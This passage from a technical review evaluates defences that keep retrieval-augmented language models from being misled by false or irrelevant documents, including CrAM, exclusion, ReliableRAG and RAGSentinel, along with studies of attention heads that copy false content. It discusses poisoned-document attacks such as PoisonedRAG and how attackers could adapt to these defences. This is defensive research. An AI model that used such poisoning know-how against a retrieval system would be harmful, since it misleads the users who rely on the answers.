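| Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | 28.9 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 29.9 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 33.1 | 22.4 | 36.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 |
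| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 51.5 | 64.4 | 63.7 |

Blanking out the answer lowered CrAM's score in every row, by 3.1 to 3.7 points on Natural Questions and 0.7 to 2.0 on TriviaQA. CrAM still beat ordinary RAG by 16 to 30 points on the same blanked-out items, so the leak explains only a small part of its success.

Ordinary RAG did not consistently benefit from the leak. Removing the answer changed its scores by less than 2 points, and some rose. A plausible explanation is that a model that processes the full false item is also influenced by the denial. Once CrAM has weakened the item's argument, the name "Apple" can work as a hint.

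The leak has a larger effect on the case for choosing heads. Deng and colleagues argue that choosing heads is necessary because masking the false item in all heads did worse than CrAM on every model. But masking all heads also hides the leaked answer, while CrAM lets some of it through. If the comparison uses CrAM's scores with the answer blanked out, its advantage disappears on two of the three models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-13B, where it scores within 1.6 points of the all-heads variant.

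That comparison is imperfect because the all-heads variant ran on the original false items, although a complete mask should make the wording of those items almost irrelevant. Only Llama3-8B still clearly benefits from choosing heads, by 11 to 12 points. It is also the model on which the all-heads mask does strangely badly compared with leaving the document out.

The leak may also have influenced which heads CrAM edits. If the calibration and validation items also named the right answer, as the shared prompt suggests, the validation step would have given higher scores to any choice of how many heads to edit that let the model use that answer. Removing the answer from only the test items would not correct this.

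The leak is a fair test in one respect, because real articles that deny a fact often state it first, and many false articles contain useful true sentences. A method that can still use those sentences has an advantage over deleting the whole article, although an attacker who knows this can leave the right answer out.

### Damping compared with deletion

The first column of the table shows the accuracy that perfect exclusion would achieve, because deleting the false item leaves only the four Wikipedia passages. With the answer blanked out, CrAM scored lower than that in four of the six rows. The largest gaps were on TriviaQA, where Llama2-13B scored 57.9% against 62.5% and Qwen1.5-7B scored 51.7% against 55.3%. In the other two rows, CrAM scored 1.0 and 0.7 points higher, differences small enough to be due to chance.

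If the scores are reliable, deletion is the better choice. It is at least as accurate on average, needs no calibration, shortens the prompt and works with a closed model.

When credibility scores are unreliable, deleting low-scoring documents can remove true ones entirely. Suppose five documents score 9, 9, 8, 4 and 2, the last is false, and the fourth is a true passage that contains the answer. Excluding documents that score below 5 removes both. CrAM gives the fourth document a normalised score of (4 − 2)/(9 − 2), or about 0.29, so the chosen heads can still attend to it weakly, and the other heads attend to it as before.

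A fixed threshold can also keep a false document that a lenient rater scores too high. CrAM's relative scale avoids this, but in the chosen heads it masks the lowest-scoring document even if that document is true.

The 1.4 to 4.5 points by which CrAM beat exclusion with GPT ratings could therefore come from either its softer treatment of doubtful documents or its scoring of documents relative to each other. A baseline that always deletes the lowest-scoring document would help to separate the two, since it would be relative but not soft. Deng and colleagues did not include that baseline or report their exclusion threshold.

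The comparison with exclusion also used only the false items that name the right answer. CrAM could use this leak on every question, whereas exclusion lost it whenever it correctly deleted the item. Subtracting the points CrAM gained from the leak with ideal labels from each of its leads roughly corrects for this.

| Model and questions | CrAM's lead over exclusion | Worth of the leak, ideal labels | Difference |
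|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, Natural Questions | 1.5 | 3.2 | −1.7 |
| Llama2-13B, Natural Questions | 1.4 | 3.7 | −2.3 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

This correction reduces the average lead from about 2.7 points to 0.3. It is probably too large, because exclusion also benefits from the leak when it fails to delete a false item, and because the leak may help CrAM less when the ratings are wrong. A proper test would repeat the GPT comparison with the answer blanked out. Until someone does that, the evidence that damping beats exclusion with imperfect scores is limited, and most of it comes from Llama3-8B.

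### A model trained to use the scores

Another option is credibility-aware generation (CAG), which fine-tunes a model to take credibility into account, using prompts that contain documents with credibility scores. Deng and colleagues compared CrAM on Llama2-13B with a CAG model built from the same base model, using ideal labels and one to three false items.

CAG tends to write long answers, which makes exact match useless as a measure. The main comparison instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of the output's words that belong to the right answer (precision) with the share of the right answer's words that appear in the output (recall):

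$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

CrAM had the higher F1 with every number of false items tested. But F1 also penalises extra words, even when the answer is correct. If the right answer is "Apple" and the model writes "iPhone was developed by Apple", precision is 1/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.33.

The researchers therefore added a more lenient measure that counts an output as right if the correct answer appears anywhere in it. CrAM still did best in most settings, though no longer in all. This measure has the opposite bias, because it would accept "Google, not Apple" when the answer is Apple, and a long answer that repeats the false item's denial could easily contain such a phrase. CrAM is probably at least as good as CAG here, but it is hard to tell how much better.

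### Reruns on other models

Two papers from August 2026 used CrAM as a baseline for newer defences. Neither found it to be the strongest option.

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested CrAM on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections (HotPotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue), three models (Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B), and one false document per question. In one setting, the documents had the same ideal scores as in the original CrAM experiment. In the other, the language model GLM-4-Flash rated them with an AUC of 0.86, somewhat better than GPT-3.5's 0.801. The table shows their EM scores averaged over the nine combinations of model and collection.

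| Method | Ideal scores | GLM-4-Flash ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 29.4 | – |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 13.1 | – |
| CrAM | 29.1 | 20.4 |
| Score in prompt | 31.9 | 24.6 |
| Exclusion | – | 24.7 |
| ReliableRAG, shorter-context version | 43.0 | 30.3 |

CrAM again undid nearly all the damage when the scores were ideal, which is good evidence that the main result is not limited to one laboratory or one set of false texts. The leak probably helped here too. The one false document that Jiang and colleagues reproduce contains the right answer, Donald Duck, because it says that a deal with Disney involved Mickey Mouse and not Donald Duck.

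Writing the ideal scores into the prompt, the simplest competitor to CrAM, did better than in the original test. It beat CrAM in six of the nine comparisons on exact match and five on F1. Some of its lead on exact match reflects the form of the answers. With Llama3-8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was 10.7 points ahead on exact match but only 5.4 ahead on F1. Even so, it roughly matched CrAM with one sentence of instructions, while CrAM requires access to every attention head.

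With GLM-4-Flash's ratings, exclusion beat CrAM in seven of the nine EM comparisons, tied one and lost one. This is further evidence for writing the scores into the prompt but little evidence about deletion, so it doesn't clearly reverse the original finding about imperfect scores. Jiang and colleagues built their exclusion method on top of the score-in-prompt method, and the two methods' results are identical on two of the three collections and differ by at most 0.2 points of EM on the third. The threshold evidently removed almost nothing that affected the answers.

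*ReliableRAG* splits each document into short factual statements with a subject, a relation and an object, and a language model rates the credibility of each statement from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the statements by a weighted sum of their credibility and their relevance to the question, joins the best ones into chains of reasoning, and answers from those chains. Rating statements separately addresses a problem with CrAM, which gives a partly false article a single score.

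But much of its large lead must come from organising the evidence better, which helps on multi-hop questions with or without misinformation. With ideal scores it averaged 43.0%, well above the 29.4% that ordinary RAG achieved with no false document present.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested CrAM against poisoned documents, which are written to rank highly for a question and make the model give a chosen wrong answer. Each prompt contained ten documents, one of them poisoned. The test used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO (a collection of search queries).

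The next table shows results for PoisonedRAG, one of the three attacks, averaged over the three collections. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 45 | 53 / 40 | 47 / 45 |
| CrAM | 44 / 45 | 65 / 31 | 61 / 25 |
| InstructRAG | 53 / 41 | 63 / 33 | 54 / 40 |
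| RobustRAG | 71 / 15 | 71 / 12 | 61 / 22 |
| AstuteRAG | 73 / 13 | 74 / 16 | 61 / 20 |
| TrustRAG | 73 / 16 | 79 / 12 | 66 / 21 |
| RAGSentinel | 68 / 6 | 66 / 5 | 67 / 9 |

InstructRAG uses instructions to help the model resist misleading documents. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each document and combines the answers. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG check the documents against the model's own knowledge. RAGSentinel passes each document through a second model and measures how the document changes that model's internal state. It then deletes the documents whose effect differs most from the majority's.

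CrAM helped Llama and Qwen, but Mistral was less accurate with CrAM than with no defence. When Quan and colleagues combined PoisonedRAG with a second attack on HotpotQA, the attacks on Mistral succeeded on 86% of questions with CrAM and 80% with no defence.

The credibility scores are a more likely cause than the model. Quan and colleagues class CrAM among the methods that detect bad documents by checking whether the documents agree with each other, which the published method does not do. If the rerun produced its scores differently from the published method, its results may reflect those scores more than the attention edit. The model itself is an unlikely cause because, in Jiang and colleagues' test, CrAM with ideal scores doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on HotPotQA, from 18.5% to 37.2%.

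Quan and colleagues also measured accuracy with no attack. CrAM lowered it by 1.7 to 4.0 points on average, depending on the model, which fits the tendency of min-max normalisation to mask a good document when there is no bad one. RAGSentinel lowered it by 12 points on Llama-3.1-8B. This loss explains why the two defences had almost the same accuracy on Llama under attack, 65% and 66%, even though the attack succeeded six times as often against CrAM. With only 100 questions per collection, differences of a few points on any single collection mean little.

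Both reruns appeared in 2026, but every model they used with CrAM dates from 2023 or 2024. There seems to be no published rerun on an open-weight model from 2025 or 2026. The most informative rerun would compare CrAM with the score-in-prompt method on such a model. Llama3-8B already used written scores much better than the two older models did, so damping might add little on a newer one.

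## Whether the chosen heads are specific to unreliable text

CrAM's accuracy gains show that damping the chosen heads helps when a prompt contains a false document, but not what those heads do the rest of the time. The model could use them specifically to take in misinformation, or it could use them to read every document. The calibration search gives both kinds of head the same score.

### From a lower probability to a head for false text

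The case for heads that specialise in unreliable text has three steps.

1. When an experimenter stops a head from attending to the false article, the probability of "Google" falls.
2. The head therefore carries the false claim from the article to the answer.
3. The head is therefore specific to unreliable text.

Step 1 is a measurement, and for heads near the top of a ranking averaged over 100 questions it is fairly safe.

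Step 2 is probably right for most of these heads, but masking a document also increases a head's attention to the remaining text, and that alone can lower the wrong answer's probability. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the false article but takes nothing from it that affects the answer. The other half adds 1 point to the logit of "Apple", which cancels a 1-point lead that "Google" has from the rest of the model. If only these two answers are possible, "Google" has a probability of 0.50. Masking the article doubles the head's contribution to "Apple" to 2 points, and the probability of "Google" falls to 0.27. The head gets an indirect effect of 0.23 although it never carried the false claim.

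Step 3 doesn't follow. A head that copies a company's name from whichever document it attends to would get a high score, because the experimenter masks only the false article in the calibration prompts and records only the probability of "Google". The head would have copied "Apple" just as well if the article had named Apple, but the search doesn't include that case.

Heads that copy in this way exist. Kukreja and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed in a single token. They then replaced what the heads read at that position in one prompt with the value from the other, while holding the attention weights fixed. In all five models, the outputs of the selected copying heads moved towards the replacement token and away from the original, more than those of control heads did.

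CrAM also appears to edit more than half of Llama3-8B's heads, which makes specialisation unlikely for most of them.

The calibration documents may add another confound, because a typical false item names both Google and Apple. A head that attends to "Google" in the article gets a positive effect, while a head that attends to "Apple" may get a negative one, even though both copy from the same unreliable document. Part of the ranking could therefore reflect which name a head tends to attend to.

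Deng and colleagues do not take step 3, and call the chosen heads only "influential". CrAM can work without specialised heads because the credibility score already identifies the text to distrust. Damping a general copying head's attention to the false article removes the false claim without stopping the head from attending to the other documents.

Specificity matters more when the credibility scores are wrong or missing. If a rater gives a true document the lowest score, damping a general copying head removes a true claim as effectively as a false one. Damping a head that copied only false text would do little harm in that case. If such heads existed, an operator without credibility scores could switch them off.

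### The missing control

The way to test step 3 is to repeat the measurement with a true document and the right answer. For each head, the experimenter masks the true document and records how far the probability of the right answer falls. The difference between the two effects measures specificity:

$$\Delta_h = \text{IE}_h^{\text{false}} - \text{IE}_h^{\text{true}}$$

A table with invented numbers shows what the comparison would add.

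| Head | Effect with a false document | Effect with a true document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

CrAM would rank these three heads equally, although only B is plausibly specific to unreliable text. A copies from either document, and C does more for true documents than for false ones. Deng and colleagues did not run this control. They also did not compare the chosen heads with a random set of the same size, which would have shown how much the ranking contributes.

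A fair control would use the same number of documents for each answer, most simply one document at a time. The CrAM prompts contain one false item and four Wikipedia passages, several of which may state the right answer. Masking one of those passages would barely lower the right answer's probability, because the model could still read the answer in the others. Every head would then seem to specialise in false text.

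The two documents should also match in style and length. CrAM's false items are news stories and its true documents are encyclopedia passages, so a head that responds to news writing would look like one that responds to falsehood. GPT-3.5 could write both versions from the same instructions, with only the answer changed.

A further problem is that the model has often stored the right answer already. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of whichever answer the document names. With the false document, the two answers are tied, and masking the document in that head lowers the wrong answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.27. With the true document, stored knowledge and the text agree, and "Apple" leads by 4, so the same mask lowers its probability only from 0.982 to 0.953. The head's effect looks eight times as large with the false document, even though the head does the same thing in both cases.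 Comparing changes in the gap between the two logits would avoid this, since that gap changes by 1 each time.

Even then, a head could be responding to text that conflicts with the model's memory rather than to false text. Telling these apart requires questions on which the model's memory is wrong.

| | Document agrees with the model's memory | Document contradicts the model's memory |
|---|---|---|
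| True document | A familiar fact | A correction of an outdated fact |
| False document | A misconception that the model shares | A false claim about a familiar fact |

A head specific to false text would have large effects only when the text is false. A head that responds to conflict would have large effects whenever there is a conflict, whether the text is true or false, and a general copying head would have them in every case. CrAM's calibration covers only false text.

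The experimenter would also need to measure the false-document effect again on new questions. The top heads out of 1,024 were selected partly by chance, so their effects will shrink on any new set of prompts. Comparing their original scores with new scores for true documents would therefore make ordinary copying heads look specific to unreliable text.

A head can also be specific to unreliable text only if the model can detect some difference between that text and reliable text. The head could respond to a conflict with stored facts or other documents, or to a suspicious source or style. But when a single document makes a claim about an obscure person, a true version and a false version can read identically, and the model has no way to tell them apart. Pradhan and Goley's probes give little reason to expect a reliable internal signal for bad evidence.

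Campregher and colleagues needed this kind of comparison to find that the heads that counteract copying suppress true statements as well as false ones.

### Heads that copy false labels

Among studies of heads that carry false content, the one by Halawi and colleagues comes close to running the missing control, because it measured how removing heads affected results on both correct and incorrect prompts. Each prompt contains up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In the incorrect prompts, every label is shifted by one class, so vegetables might be labelled "sport", sports "animal" and animals "plant/vegetable". Halawi and colleagues call the heads that copy these labels false induction heads.

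They looked for such heads with a score based on attention. If $a_i$ is a head's attention from the new item to the label of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels, the score is

$$\text{PM}_h = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{other classes}} a_i$$

Suppose the new item is "beet". A head gives 0.3 of its attention to the label after "tomato", 0.3 to the label after "garlic", and 0.05 each to the labels after "hockey" and "horse". With three possible labels, its score is 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. The score would still be 0.55 if all the labels were correct and the head attended to the same positions, because the formula depends on whether each example belongs to the same class as the new item, not on whether its label is correct. The heads are called "false" induction heads because Halawi and colleagues averaged the score over prompts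 with wrong labels.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, were selected using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. These heads clearly promote false labels. On that dataset, they raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, while random sets of five heads averaged −0.04.

Removing the chosen heads helped much more on incorrect prompts than it hurt on correct ones, which is evidence that they are specific to unreliable text. GPT-J's accuracy averaged 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with shifted ones. Removing the heads closed very roughly 11 points of this 28-point gap and lowered accuracy on correct prompts by only 1.26 points.

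However, another of their experiments suggests that accuracy on correct prompts is a poor test of what a late head does. When they removed every attention head after layer 16, roughly 190 of GPT-J's 448, accuracy on correct prompts fell from 65.5% to 64.5%, about as little as when they removed five. Many of those 190 heads must do something useful with correct text, so the small drop from removing the five is only weak evidence that they don't copy correct labels.

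The same experiment does provide evidence that the five heads matter for incorrect prompts. Removing all the late heads closed about 40% of the average gap, barely more than removing only those five.

Prompts in which half of the labels are false help test whether the five heads copy only false labels or any label. If they copy only false labels, removing them should still help a good deal. If they copy any label, they would pass on right and wrong labels about equally, and removing them should change little. Removing them closed 15.1% of a gap of about 12 points, a gain of around 2 points, compared with 11 when all the labels were wrong. This looks more like copying any label. But removing five random heads widened the same gap by 16.5%, so differences of 2 points are too noisy to tell which explanation is right.

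The location of the heads is also ambiguous evidence. Their scores rise at about the depth where accuracy on correct and incorrect prompts begins to diverge. Halawi and colleagues connect this to the model computing whether each example is correct. But a head also can't favour labels from the same class until the model has identified "beet" and "tomato" as vegetables. This could place the heads in later layers even if the model never computes whether a label is right.

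Arbitrary labels would give a better test. If the prompt labels positive film reviews "A" and negative ones "B", the model can only learn the labels by copying, and neither label is true or false. Removing the five heads should lower accuracy if they are general copying heads. Halawi and colleagues used such labels to study the model's layers, but not to test the heads.

### Heads for the prompt and heads for memory

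In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) distinguish context heads, which extract an answer from the prompt, from memory heads, which recall one the model has stored. They used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", where "Rome" is the context answer and "Paris" is the memory answer. They kept only countries whose capitals the model already knew.

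To find context heads, they first run the model on the original prompt and record every head's output. They then run it with an unknown-word token in place of "Rome". Finally, they rerun the original prompt with one head's output taken from the second run and all the other heads fixed at their original outputs. The head's score is the resulting fall in the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris":

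$$S_c(h) = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big]_{\text{one head replaced}}$$

Fixing the other heads prevents them from compensating for the change. CrAM's search does not fix them. For memory heads, the researchers hide the country's name instead and measure the preference for "Paris" over "Rome".

They then set the outputs of selected heads to zero. Across eight models, switching off the heads that worked against stored knowledge raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that worked against the prompt raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off a few per cent of a model's heads can therefore largely determine which source it uses.

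In these prompts, the text is always false and the model's memorized answer is always true, so they can't be used to distinguish a head that copies from any document from one that takes up only falsehoods. Both would get high scores as context heads. The name "context head" is the more cautious choice because it doesn't imply anything about truth.

A test with real documents suggests that the heads that resist the prompt do so whether or not its text is true. Jin and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They then switched off heads that had worked against the false statements about capitals. Recall, their measure of how often the model gave the correct answer, rose from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. The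 paper's reported gain of 6.2 points also includes the effect of a prompt telling the model to rely on the passages.

The heads that counteracted false statements therefore also interfered with the model's use of useful passages. Removing heads chosen by a cruder measure based on gradients left recall within 0.6 points of the original, so the gain does not come from removing just any heads. This agrees with what Campregher and colleagues found for the heads that counteract copying.

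Context heads, which carry text from the prompt, are closer to the heads CrAM is meant to damp. The matching test would switch them off while the passages are true. Jin and colleagues report no such test, and say that the effect of removing heads on a model's original abilities remains unexplored. They also warn that both types of head may have other functions, such as helping the model follow connections across the whole text.

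Models copy true statements as well as false ones. When the prompt gave both the right capital and a wrong one, GPT-2 XL chose the right one 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the prompt indicated that the model was now copying "Paris" from the true sentence instead of recalling it from memory. The experiment blocked attention in whole layers, so it doesn't establish that the heads that copied "Paris" are the same ones that copied "Rome" in the earlier prompts.

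The 97.6% also shows that something in the model favoured the true sentence. The obvious explanation is that this sentence agreed with the model's stored knowledge, although it also came first in the prompt template, which may have helped. A preference based on stored knowledge would not help with facts the model doesn't know.

### Overlap with retrieval heads

If the heads that cause harm differ from those that read useful text, ranking heads by each role should put different heads at the top. To test this for irrelevant text, Kukreja and colleagues ranked heads by intrusion score and by retrieval score, then counted how many appeared in both top twenties.

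Two unrelated lists of $m$ and $n$ heads, from a model with $N$ heads, would share $mn/N$ heads on average by chance. The next table compares the observed overlaps with this number. Its last three columns show how the right answer's logit changed when Kukreja and colleagues masked the added passage from the intrusion heads that were not also top retrieval heads.

| Model | Heads in both top twenties | Expected by chance | Passage states the answer | Short irrelevant passage | Long irrelevant passage |
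|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.39 | −0.056 | +0.052 | +0.070 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.39 | −0.083 | +0.001 | +0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 0.51 | −0.233 | −0.107 | −0.030 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 0.39 | −0.108 | +0.159 | +0.087 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3 | 0.33 | −0.034 | +0.150 | +0.369 |

Kukreja and colleagues describe the two populations as largely distinct, and 14 to 17 of the twenty intrusion heads are absent from the retrieval list. But the overlap is still 8 to 13 times what chance would produce. Some of it probably comes from how the heads are scored. A head's support for the right answer can fall only if the head normally provides some, and a head gets a high retrieval score only if it writes strongly towards the right answer. Both rankings therefore favour heads that matter for the answer.

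The lists also vary somewhat with the discovery examples. When the researchers resampled these examples, the resulting intrusion lists were on average as similar as lists that share 13 to 16 of their twenty heads, depending on the model. An overlap of 3 to 6 is well below that, so the two rankings do measure different things. The exact counts would still vary with the examples and the cut-off of twenty. They also depend on which layers are included. If only late layers are counted, Llama-3.1-8B's two lists share five heads instead of three, and the lists for its instruction-tuned version also share five.

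The masking results test this more directly because they show what the heads do with useful text. When the passage stated the answer, masking the chosen heads lowered the right answer's logit in all five models, even with the shared heads excluded from the masking. Masking random sets of heads at similar depths changed it by −0.015 to +0.042. In Llama and Mistral, the loss with a helpful passage was at least as large as the gain with a short irrelevant one. The chosen heads evidently also help the models use helpful text to some extent. The heads found only on the retrieval list mattered more for helpful passages in four of the models and less in Pythia.

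The evidence therefore suggests that the heads differ in degree. Some contribute more when the text is useful, others do more harm when it is irrelevant, and a group in between does both.

### Overlap with entrainment heads

Entrainment is a model's tendency to make any token more likely once it has appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama see, llama do*, identified heads responsible for it. These heads could well score highly in CrAM's search, because they would promote "Google" after a false article containing that word. They would also promote "Apple" after a true article.

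Kukreja and colleagues compared their intrusion ranking for Llama-3.1-8B with the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published for questions about capitals. The top twenty intrusion heads include none of those 36, and none of the 29 that Kukreja and colleagues found when they reproduced the entrainment search.

The lack of overlap between the 36 heads and the twenty is weak evidence that the two sets are separate, because chance alone would produce it about half the time. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from 1,024 heads, would share 0.70 heads on average. Further down the ranking, the overlap is close to chance and sometimes a little above it.

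| Top intrusion heads counted | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the 36 entrainment heads | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Expected by chance | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 2.11 | 3.52 | 5.27 |

The counts show that the intrusion search did not simply find the entrainment heads again, but not that the two groups overlap less than chance would predict. The groups differ more clearly in depth. Of the 20 intrusion heads, 17 lie in the last third of the layers, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

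The intrusion heads also resemble the entrainment heads in promoting words that appear in the prompt. In all five models, the top twenty intrusion heads promoted words from the irrelevant passage more strongly when the passage was present than when neutral filler replaced it. A head can therefore promote words from the prompt without being on the published entrainment list, which covers one model and one type of question.

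### The gap for false claims

None of these overlap counts involves false text. Kukreja and colleagues chose the intrusion heads using irrelevant passages, which do not offer a rival answer as a false document does. The heads that copy "Google" from a false article probably overlap more with retrieval heads than intrusion heads do, because finding the answer in a sentence involves the same work whether the sentence is true or false. These experiments did not test whether the heads that copy misinformation can be separated from retrieval heads.

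Their prompts already include most of the material for this test. One version of the question about Germany's capital begins "Germany's capital city is Berlin", which raises the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8. Another begins "The capital of Germany is Munich", which lowers it by 2.6. An experimenter could rank heads by how strongly they retrieve "Berlin" from the first sentence and "Munich" from the second, then count the top heads that the two rankings share. However, only the false sentence repeats the wording of the question, which would favor induction heads in the second ranking. A fair comparison would use the same sentence twice and change only the city.

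## Whether the effect carries over to other tasks and other unreliable text

An operator who chooses which heads to damp using a hundred questions paired with generated news items will then damp the same heads on whatever text the retriever finds. Whether the edit still works depends on how the new tasks and text differ from those used for calibration.

### Five things that can change

The effect may need to carry over to new questions from the same dataset, or to a different task, such as arithmetic instead of trivia. The unreliable text may have another style, such as a forum post instead of a news story. The prompt may place the documents after the question or include a different number of them. Someone may also want to use the same heads in another model, such as a later version of the first.

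Most of the evidence comes from three methods: CrAM, the masking of intrusion heads, and PASTA, which Zhang and colleagues use to steer attention towards text that a user has marked.

| What changes | CrAM | Intrusion-head masking | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the same dataset | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Task | Heads chosen again for each dataset | Tested on four tasks | Tested on four tasks |
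| Style of unreliable text | One style of generated news | Several kinds of irrelevant text, none of it false | No text marked as unreliable |
| Prompt layout | Only the number of false items | Damage measured, but not the benefit of masking | Reworded questions on one task |
| Model | Heads chosen again | Heads chosen again | Heads chosen again |

Nobody has transferred a set of heads between unrelated models, and it would make little sense to try, because head 14 in layer 30 of one model has no counterpart in a separately trained model. The most important empty cell for damping is in the third row, since nobody has used any of these methods to apply heads selected on one kind of false text to another kind.

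### What CrAM's calibration test covers

Deng and colleagues searched for heads separately for each model and each of their two question collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They did not test whether the heads found on Natural Questions also worked on TriviaQA, or compare the two lists. All their false texts were short, CNN-style news pieces. CrAM's accuracy gains therefore show that the effect carries over to new questions, but not whether it carries over to a new dataset or a new kind of falsehood.

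Changing the number of calibration examples moved exact match by at most 4 percentage points, and the paper concludes that ten examples are enough. But every example came from the same source, so the test shows only how much the result depends on the number and choice of examples from that source. Adding more news items would not show how the heads handle other unreliable text, such as a forged medical leaflet.

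The stability is also less surprising if CrAM edits as many heads as its published chart suggests. Two random sets of 559 heads from Llama3-8B's 1,024 would share about 305, and two random sets of 894 would share about 780. Rankings from different samples could therefore differ considerably and still lead to much the same edit. Also, 4 points is not negligible here, since CrAM beat simply excluding low-scoring documents by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

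The tests that put more false items in each prompt or blanked out the right answer changed the unreliable text only slightly, because every false item kept the same style and supported the same wrong answer.

### Intrusion heads on four other tasks

Kukreja and colleagues provide the strongest positive evidence. They used short factual prompts to choose about ten heads in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, then masked the same heads on four very different tasks.

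Their measure is the share of lost accuracy that the mask restores. If $C$ is the accuracy without added irrelevant text, $D$ the accuracy with it, and $E$ the accuracy with the text and the mask, recovery is

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{E - D}{C - D}$$

On the arithmetic task GSM-IC, adding one irrelevant sentence lowered Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%. Masking ten heads raised it to 51%, recovering 13 of the 28 lost points (46.4%).

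| Task | Irrelevant text added | Recovery, ten heads | Recovery, twenty heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Extra quantities in an arithmetic problem | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC | One sentence in an arithmetic problem | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia paragraphs beside the two that hold the answer | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts beside the relevant one | 63.3% | 35.9% |

This test is demanding in some respects because the task, the added text and its position all changed at once. Much of the new text was also on a related subject, unlike the sentences about computers and springs used to find the heads. If the heads were useful only for questions about capitals, damping them should not have worked here.

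The averages are less reliable than they look. The GSM-IC figure averages only two results, 46.4% for Mistral and 70.6% for Llama. For PubMedQA, the appendix gives a recovery of 45.3% instead of 63.3%, and 17.7% instead of 35.9% for twenty heads. Calculating recovery from the published accuracies for each condition gives the lower figures. Using 45.3% lowers the average over the four tasks from 56.9% to 52.4%.

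Average recovery also gives small losses as much weight as large ones. One irrelevant abstract lowered Llama's PubMedQA score by 4 points, and the mask restored 3 of them, a recovery of 75%. Two abstracts lowered the score by 28 points, and the mask restored 4, a recovery of 14%.

Conditions in which the added text did no harm are excluded because there is no loss to recover. The mask had its worst result in one of these conditions, where Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 62% to 66% with one extra abstract, then fell to 57% when ten heads were masked. The ten-head mask gained an average of 14.5 points on HotpotQA and 5.5 on PubMedQA across all the reported conditions, including these.

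The HotpotQA results show a stranger pattern when separated by the number of added paragraphs. Each cell below gives accuracy without the mask, then with ten heads masked.

| Model | No added paragraphs | Four added | Six added | Eight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 → 44 | 22 → 56 | 18 → 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 → 42 | 30 → 59 | 24 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 → 46 | 26 → 48 | 22 → 52 |
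| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 → 36 | 22 → 40 | 18 → 38 |

With four added paragraphs, the mask barely helped, although the models had lost 10 to 32 points of accuracy. With six, it raised accuracy by 18 to 34 points. The masked models were more accurate with six irrelevant paragraphs than with four, and it is hard to see why more noise would help. The PubMedQA results are odd in the same way. With two added abstracts, the mask raised accuracy by 4 points in Llama and not at all in the other models. With four, it raised accuracy by 7 points in Llama, 21 in Mistral and 26 in Qwen.

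Some masked runs seem to have used more questions than the unmasked runs beside them. Every unmasked accuracy published for these two tasks is an even percentage, as a test on 50 questions would give, and so is every masked accuracy with four paragraphs or two abstracts. Some of the other masked accuracies are odd, such as 47% and 59%, which 50 questions cannot produce. In the eight conditions where the numbers of questions seem to match, the mask raised accuracy by an average of 0.75 points, against an average loss of about 21 points.

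A different sample of questions alone is unlikely to produce gains of 18 to 34 points in four models, so the mask probably helps. But another difference in the set-up could account for part of the gain, and checking this would require the outputs for each question. Until that is done, "about half of the loss" is best read as a provisional estimate.

The comparison between ten and twenty heads is more consistent, with the larger set, which includes retrieval heads, recovering less on all four tasks.

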